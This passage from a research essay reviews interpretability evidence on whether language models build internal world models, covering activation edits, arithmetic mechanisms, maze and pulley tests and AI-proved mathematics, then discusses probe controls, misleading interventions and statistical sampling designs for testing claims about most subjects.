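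The researchers also swapped the answers themselves, to test whether swapping the "spider" direction changes the answer directly because that direction contains a bit of "8". Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number.

Earlier studies had found similar evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a range of tasks, including one that requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found small sets of neurons for the separate steps of that task and showed that steering them could change a model's output.

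The Anthropic researchers then tested whether different tasks draw on the same representation. They replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. If it had stored a separate association for each question, one edit would probably not have changed all the answers. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when applied at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. In most failures, the original concept had been only weakly active, so the model may have been using another representation that the method missed.

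These results show that models use internal representations of familiar things, and that several tasks sometimes share the same representation. They do not qualify for the grade "carried over", which concerns learning a new task. They also involve fixed facts about France, whereas the Othello edits changed a board position that every move alters.

Different tasks may use the same information in different ways, even within one model. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A researcher who had tried only the second task might have concluded that the model did not represent the language, or that the representation had no effect.

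The researchers also removed the most active of these directions throughout the text. Anthropic reports that performance on multi-step reasoning then fell to near zero, while the model remained fluent and was still about as good at finding facts in a passage. A model can therefore do many ordinary language tasks without the representations it needs for multi-step reasoning.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Anthropic released the code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can check how the method works but cannot repeat the experiments on Claude itself.

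### Many methods for one sum

Arithmetic shows how a web-trained model may differ from a toy model on the same subject. Beckmann and Queloz describe a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around like hours on a clock. The model first memorized its examples, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to get nearly all new sums right as well. It had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add by rotating, a single principle that covers every sum.

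When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, it used several methods at once. One estimated the total at around 92, another indicated that it ended in 95, and a third that it ended in 5. The first and third can be enough to determine the answer. If the estimate is accurate to within a few units, the total lies between about 88 and 97, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

Models can also work through longer calculations in order. When the Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42, and then the answer 49, reached the top of their readout in successively later layers. Interventions confirmed that the model used these values at those layers. A model may therefore work through a problem in sequence and still rely on a collection of rough methods within each step.

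Beckmann and Queloz call such cases parallel mechanisms and regard them as the norm in language models. The mechanisms, which may include a general procedure, can support or compete with one another. They cite research on syllogisms that found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument. Other mechanisms respond to whether the content is plausible, and can override this circuit. The model was thus less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruits. A model can therefore have the general procedure and still answer wrongly, or reach a right answer through another mechanism.

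Mitchell argues that language models' reliance on many separate heuristics is a reason to doubt that they understand what they are doing. Beckmann and Queloz agree with her that limited memory pushes people towards simple principles, but reply that a system without that limit may not need them to understand. They acknowledge that other researchers think relying on many separate heuristics makes models worse at generalising and learning.

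How the mechanisms behave together in unfamiliar cases matters more to this dispute than how many there are. A rough total and a last digit combine to give the exact sum. Tagging an object as removed also gives the right answer, until a second object with the same name appears. If different mechanisms determine the output on different inputs, there may be no single answer to whether even one model has a world model of arithmetic.

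### Mazes, pulleys and simulated worlds

Researchers can run behavioural tests even on models whose internals only the company can inspect. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat on mazes. These models are from an earlier generation than those in the StateBench study. On mazes from five-by-five to seven-by-seven squares, Gemini answered correctly 80–86% of the time when the text listed which squares were connected. With visual grid formats, it was correct 16–34% of the time, even though it could write out its reasoning in both cases.

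The researchers conclude that the models lack robust spatial world models. They also found that the models did not build on earlier answers when asked successive questions about the same maze. But the effect of format has two possible explanations. The model may have no stable picture of the maze, or it may misread the grid before it can form one. A list of connections removes the need to read the grid. Asking the model to convert the grid into a list first would help distinguish between these explanations.

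Robertson and Wolff (2025) ran into a similar problem in *LLM world models are mental*, when they asked GPT-4, GPT-4 Vision, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for the mechanical advantage of pulley systems. With a mechanical advantage of 4, lifting a weight takes only a quarter of the force. The models received the code for drawing each diagram but no picture, so they had to reconstruct the layout from coordinates. The researchers presented each of the 810 diagrams five times.

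The models gave the exact answer 23–26% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates mostly followed the number of pulleys, which is a reasonable guide but can mislead because the researchers had added pulleys that only redirected the rope. The estimates from GPT-4o, the newest of the four models, also seemed to depend somewhat on how the parts were arranged.

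Robertson and Wolff then asked which of two systems had the greater mechanical advantage. When one was a jumble of randomly placed parts, the models scored 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. When both were properly connected but one transferred no force to the weight, the score fell to 0.46, which suggests the models were guessing. They could apparently recognise a plausible arrangement of ropes and pulleys without working out what it would do. All four models are now obsolete, so the results are useful mainly as an example of how to tell a heuristic from a simulation.

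*From Word to World* reports more favourable evidence. Language models trained to predict what happens next in five text-based environments captured the environments' dynamics consistently, given enough of this training. Using such a model to check an agent's planned actions improved the results of GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, by 5.5% in a simulated online shop. Agents that started from such a model gained 15% in a simulated science laboratory. But the models were trained specifically for this prediction task, so the study shows what language models can learn with suitable training, not that they already had these world models after training on the web.

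### What new mathematics shows

By late 2026, AI models had also proved new mathematics. In November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no exact method built from the four basic operations can do fundamentally better. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, a version in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, covers methods that do not use division, while the paper's result also covers those that do. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that an unnamed internal OpenAI model produced the work. The proof connects matrix multiplication to an apparently unrelated task, checking a list for repeated items. The computer scientist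 Scott Aaronson was surprised that anyone could prove an exponent above 2.

Results like this are strong evidence against describing language models as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences without reference to meaning, at least as an account of what they produce. One bad step can ruin a long proof, so a haphazard process would hardly ever finish one. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about points in a plane that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, and independent mathematicians verified the disproof. Mediafax reports that GPT-5.5 Pro later reproduced the result by itself in eight attempts. That is far too few for luck to be a serious explanation, which makes it hard to attribute the result to a company generating an enormous number of attempts and publishing the one that worked.

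The proofs do not show how the models found them. A model that writes out its reasoning can write down the state of a problem and reread it instead of holding all of it in its activations. It might use general methods, very many specialised techniques, or both, as Claude does when adding numbers. Correct output can contain accurate information about a subject without showing how the system stores that information.

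Success in mathematics is also a poor guide to performance in other subjects. Mathematical definitions specify their objects completely, and a computer can check many of the results, so mathematics is more like Othello than like most of what people discuss with chatbots. Although a child could learn the rule for swapping variables, leading models lost track of swapped variables in StateBench results from the same autumn as the matrix proof.

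### The evidence by subject

The evidence is strongest for subjects where researchers could edit a model's activations. In the last column, "closed" means that outsiders cannot inspect the internals of the leading late-2026 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so they cannot test whether the same findings hold there.

| Subject | Web-trained models tested | Strongest evidence | Frontier models of late 2026 |
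|---|---|---|---|
| Places and times | Llama 2 (2023) | Decodable | Closed |
| Objects in boxes | CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-70B (2023–24) | Used when the question arrives, but not coherent | Closed |
| Characters' beliefs | Pretrained language models (2025 study) | Used | Closed |
| Countries, animals and other familiar concepts | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 (2025) | Used, sometimes by several tasks | Closed, except to their own developers |
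| Arithmetic | Claude 3.5 (2024), Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Used, with several methods in parallel | Closed |
| Variables that change repeatedly | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna (2026) | Behaviour only: good on simple changes, not coherent over long series of harder ones | Outputs tested, internals closed |
| Mazes | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-Chat (2025) | Behaviour only: depends heavily on format | Closed |
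| Pulleys | GPT-4, GPT-4 Vision, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus (2023–24) | Behaviour only: mostly a heuristic | Closed |
| Text-based environments | Language models with further training as simulators (2026 study) | Behaviour only: consistent after enough training | Closed |
| New mathematics | Unnamed OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro (2026) | Behaviour only: one disproof that mathematicians verified and one proof that a computer checked in part; mechanism unknown | Outputs tested, internals closed |

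## What evidence would support a claim about most cases

Researchers testing web-trained models picked places, boxes and pulleys because these subjects were convenient to test or likely to show something interesting, so the success rate on them is a poor guide to the success rate on subjects in general. This kind of selection is widespread. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers still seldom evaluate their tools for studying networks on tasks that were not cherry-picked.

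### A claim that can fail

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to first state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. For a claim about most cases, that means stating which models, subjects and inputs the claim covers, and which grade of world model counts as a pass.

Researchers could start with one released model and a published list of 500 subjects that people ask chatbots about. They might claim that in more than half of these subjects, the model uses an internal representation of the current situation when it answers ordinary questions. They would write down how to build and score the tests before drawing 20 subjects at random. They would also announce how many passes would support the claim and how many would count against it.

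These choices make it harder to explain away unfavourable results. Without a fixed list, a defender can dismiss any subject in which the model failed as a bad example, and a sceptic can do the same with the successes. If the grade isn't stated, a defender can also offer a good probe result in place of an intervention that nobody carried out.

The grade also determines which experiments are relevant. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusals, in which a model declines a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusals from the activations shows only that the two are correlated. An edit to the activations that produces refusals shows that the edited activations can affect refusals, at least on the prompts tested. It takes still stronger evidence to show that a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular request it granted. Evidence for one of these claims does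 not justify the next, so even a large random sample of probe results could show only that the state is decodable in most subjects.

### Present, used, and used for what

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare research on artificial networks with the longer history of neuroscience. They ask researchers to establish separately whether information is present in a system, whether the system uses it, and what role it plays. For example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

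Presence and use correspond to the grades "decodable" and "used", but neither establishes role. In the boxes experiment, for example, erasing the tag on a removed jar showed that the model used the tag, but not whether the tag counted against a jar in one box or in all of them.

Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a role by first working out what each candidate role implies, including what an intervention should leave unchanged. They warn that the rest of the system may also react to the intervention. For example, a zebra finch's song breaks down at once when researchers briefly silence a certain brain region, but it recovers after permanent damage to that region. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers disable an attention head.

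Hu and colleagues also recommend checking what stays the same across random initializations, training runs and model sizes, because the same computation may occur in different components. Two models can therefore both pass this check even if their representations are in different layers.

### Probes and their controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked out a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. Its selectivity is

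accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes would have looked equally informative from their real-task scores alone. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the first probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

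Control tasks are still standard advice, for instance in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a random model instead of a trained one. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the trained model makes words easy to tell apart. This is a reason to run the probe on an untrained network as well, as the Othello researchers did.

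Neither control rules out ordinary word associations as an explanation, and these matter a great deal for models trained on text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the Llama 2 work on places with static word vectors instead. These are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to appear with a given word, and no network processes the place name. Linear probes on these vectors accounted for 50–59% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with about 87% for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

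Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 79%, while Llama 2 reached about 90% on the same places. Llama 2 was also much more precise, with a typical error of 758 kilometres, compared with 2,448 for the Wikipedia vectors. But when Barenholtz left an entire continent out of the probe's training, every representation gave worse predictions for that continent than always guessing the average coordinates. A probe reading a true map of the world should have predicted those locations more accurately.

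Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world, and the comparison favored the Wikipedia vectors, because they came with each place already identified. The result shows that a probe can succeed on a subject simply because people use distinctive words when they write about it. A study of many subjects would need a control like this for each one. Shuffling the answers, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did for geography, would not be enough, because static word vectors would pass that test too.

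### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

An edit to a network's activations can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network never uses by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain how easily this can happen. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius r, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). The result, (r, r), lies r√2 from the centre, outside the circle, so the network has never been in that state. The edit is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if the new state activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

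Grant and colleagues found departures from the natural range with three common methods. They also note that some experiments multiply a feature's activity by up to 15.

The danger is greater when researchers search for the edit that works best. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a small linear network from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues. The network's state is three numbers. Changing the input changes the state by a multiple of (1, 0, 1), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. If the states for two inputs differ by (1, 0, 1), replacing the whole state of one with that of the other changes the output by 1.

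Now suppose a researcher replaces only the part of the state along the direction (1, 1, 1). The state changes by (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), and the output changes by 2 × ⅔ + ⅔ = 2. The partial edit has twice the effect of the complete one because it changes the second number, which natural inputs never do. The researcher could detect this problem by comparing the partial edit with a replacement of the whole state, but not by checking the edit's size, because the edit is smaller than the natural difference between the inputs.

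*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often such searches go wrong by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed exactly which edits depended on them. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the successful edits that one search method found on a task about choosing "he" or "she" got most of their effect from the planted pathways.

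The results for the unmodified models were more reassuring, with one exception. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on individual units being active outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one deliberately restricted search on a grammar task. The check can also miss pathways whose units all stay within their normal range.

A search with enough freedom can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed very flexible maps between a network's activations and the steps of a proposed algorithm. On one language task, their interventions gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in models with random parameters. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some such map connects any network to any algorithm. A study should therefore fix the form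 of the map in advance, preferably a linear one, and run the same search on an untrained network.

The Othello edits are less vulnerable to these problems than many others because the researchers did not search for the edit that best produced legal moves.

### Equivalent and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers could test a chatbot for coherence by telling it two versions of a story, with the events in different orders that lead to the same situation, and comparing its answers. But a chatbot that passes on ordinary examples may still make errors that an adversary would soon find, as in the chess networks, and a failure may come from misreading the format, as may have happened with the mazes.

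None of these tests directly shows how a model will behave on kinds of input that nobody has tried. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether a network's internal activity on familiar inputs could predict this. (The first author is Victoria Li, not Kenneth Li of the Othello study.) They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or unacceptable. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, two rules fitted all the training data:

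- Equal count: o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

The string `)(` obeys the equal-count rule but breaks the nesting rule, and the training data contained no strings of this kind. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in the training data. But on 1,000 strings like `)(`, 66 networks accepted every string, as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted or rejected these strings based only on the first bracket. Networks that differed only in their starting weights or the order of their training data sometimes differed by more than 90 percentage points on these strings. Testing one network per design would therefore have been a very unreliable way to learn how networks of that design usually behave.

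The researchers then looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, picked out the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. Of all the networks that rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, 68% had such a head.

They also tested predictions on held-out networks. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing would score 0.5. "Settings" means the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training.

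| Basis for the prediction | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing the settings was more useful than looking inside the network when the settings were familiar, but only the internal evidence helped when they were unfamiliar. This is encouraging for predicting how a new model will behave, but the bracket networks output a single label rather than predicting the next token. In a second experiment, the researchers studied 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions. Of the models with a comparable attention head, 76% applied the grammatical rule to unfamiliar sentences. In both experiments, the researchers knew the competing rules in advance and could train many networks, which outsiders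 cannot do with frontier models.

The attention heads that predicted the nesting rule did not always help produce it. When the researchers forced the bracket networks to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of head became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected. Networks with another type became better at it, although both types had been correlated with the nesting rule. The same edit lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. So an edit that barely changes accuracy on familiar inputs is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, and a component that predicts good behaviour may even work against it.

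### Twenty subjects drawn by lot

Suppose the researchers draw one subject at random and the model passes. If the model could pass in only 5% of the subjects on the list, this would still happen one time in twenty. The 95% lower bound on the share of subjects in which it passes is therefore only 5%. (A random pass favours a share of 90% over one of 10% by nine to one, but here any share is possible.) If the model passes in all n subjects drawn, the lower bound L satisfies

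Lⁿ = 0.05, so L = 0.05^(1/n).

Twenty passes out of twenty give a lower bound of about 86%, which would strongly support a claim about most subjects on the list. Mixed results are less clear. The intervals below are exact and two-sided, so they allow for error in both directions.

| Subjects passed | 95% interval for the share on the whole list | Bearing on "most" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 9% to 49% | Counts against it |
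| 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% | Undecided |
| 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% | Undecided |
| 15 of 20 | 51% to 91% | Supports it |

Fourteen passes out of 20 are compatible with a true share below one half. The researchers should therefore announce beforehand that 15 or more passes will support the claim and five or fewer will count against it. They may also want a larger sample, because if the true share is 70%, a study of 20 subjects will reach 15 passes only about 42% of the time. A study of 100 subjects would need 61 passes and would reach that number about 98% of the time.

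The textbook formula for such intervals is unreliable with small samples. For twenty passes out of twenty, it gives 100% with no margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends better methods and points out that the questions in a test are often related. Two hundred questions about chess, for example, still cover only one subject. Likewise, a claim about language models in general would require a sample of models, because twenty subjects tested in one model support a claim only about that model.

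All these figures assume that the researchers chose which subjects to test at random. Suppose a model would pass in 150 of the 500 subjects, or 30%. A researcher who could tell which subjects were easy could choose 20 of those 150 and report twenty passes out of twenty. The formula would still give a lower bound of 86%. Adding more hand-picked subjects would make the error look more precise, since a hundred passes out of a hundred give a bound of 97%. Drawing subjects at random and then dropping some without reporting it, because the tests did not seem to work, can cause the same error.

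### What toy models can still contribute

Toy models can't replace the random draw, but they can show how often a test is wrong. Let p be the true share of subjects in which the model has the required world model. Let s be the chance that the test detects a world model that is there, and f the chance that it reports one that is not. The expected share of passes q is then

q = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f).

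Suppose experiments on toy models show that a test detects every world model but also wrongly passes one in five of the networks that lack one. If fifteen of twenty subjects pass, the estimated share that have a world model is then about 69% rather than 75%, and the lower end of the confidence interval falls from 51% to 39%. Because that is below half, the result would no longer support a claim about most subjects.

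Researchers can measure s and f only on networks whose workings they already know. Sharkey and colleagues describe making such networks by setting the parameters by hand or by compiling a program into them. These networks may be tidier than trained ones, so a test could give more wrong results on a real language model. Planting a known pathway in a pretrained model, as Liu and Chen did, is a useful compromise. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a field focused on toy models may develop methods that do not work elsewhere.

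Toy models can also suggest which differences to look for in web-trained models. Most experiments so far have varied only one of the six differences between Othello-GPT and web-trained models at a time. Two versions of each difference give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Running each combination from five random starts would require 320 networks, not many more than in the bracket study, although networks that learn a whole game would take more compute to train.

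Such an experiment would produce predictions researchers could check. It might show that networks lose track of the state when they have few examples per rule and half the state is hidden. A web-trained model should then do worse on the randomly drawn subjects with both features. That result would give researchers some reason to trust the toy results about other subjects too. Otherwise, something the toy networks lacked must matter more.

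### Models that outsiders cannot open

Only the developer of a leading closed model can run probes and edits on it, and the developer has a stake in the results. To limit the developer's influence, outside researchers could set the pass mark and draw the subjects, while the developer runs the tests and agrees beforehand to publish every result. Readers would still have to trust the developer to run the tests properly.

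Researchers could instead study models that anyone can download, which is sound as long as they state in the conclusion that the claim covers only those models. To extend the result to frontier models, they would need to show how it changes with capability, for example by testing several generations of downloadable models. Otherwise, a result from weak models could easily underestimate strong ones.

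A third option is to claim less. Researchers can determine whether a chatbot gives consistent answers about the same situation from its outputs alone. This leaves open how the model produces the answers, but many users don't need to know that.

### Whether there is a population of subjects

Nobody can count subjects definitively, because no list of them has any special authority. Chess might be one subject, or twenty if openings and endgames count separately. This is equally a problem for those who say that language models usually lack world models. Anyone who says "usually" has some population in mind, and if they can't say which, the claim is too vague to test.

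Researchers can reduce the problem by using a list compiled for another purpose, such as a library classification, so that they don't draw the boundaries between subjects themselves. They can also repeat the study with a second list, perhaps one based on a sample of real conversations with chatbots. If the model passes in most subjects on both lists, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of the two they use. If it passes in most subjects on only one, they can report both shares and drop the word "usually".

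Subjects without a definite state, such as the happiness of a marriage, are harder to test, and leaving them out would bias the sample towards subjects that resemble board games. The researchers can at least report the range of possible answers. If they cannot test 40% of the subjects and the model passes on 80% of the rest, its pass rate for the whole list is between 48% and 88%, before allowing for sampling error.
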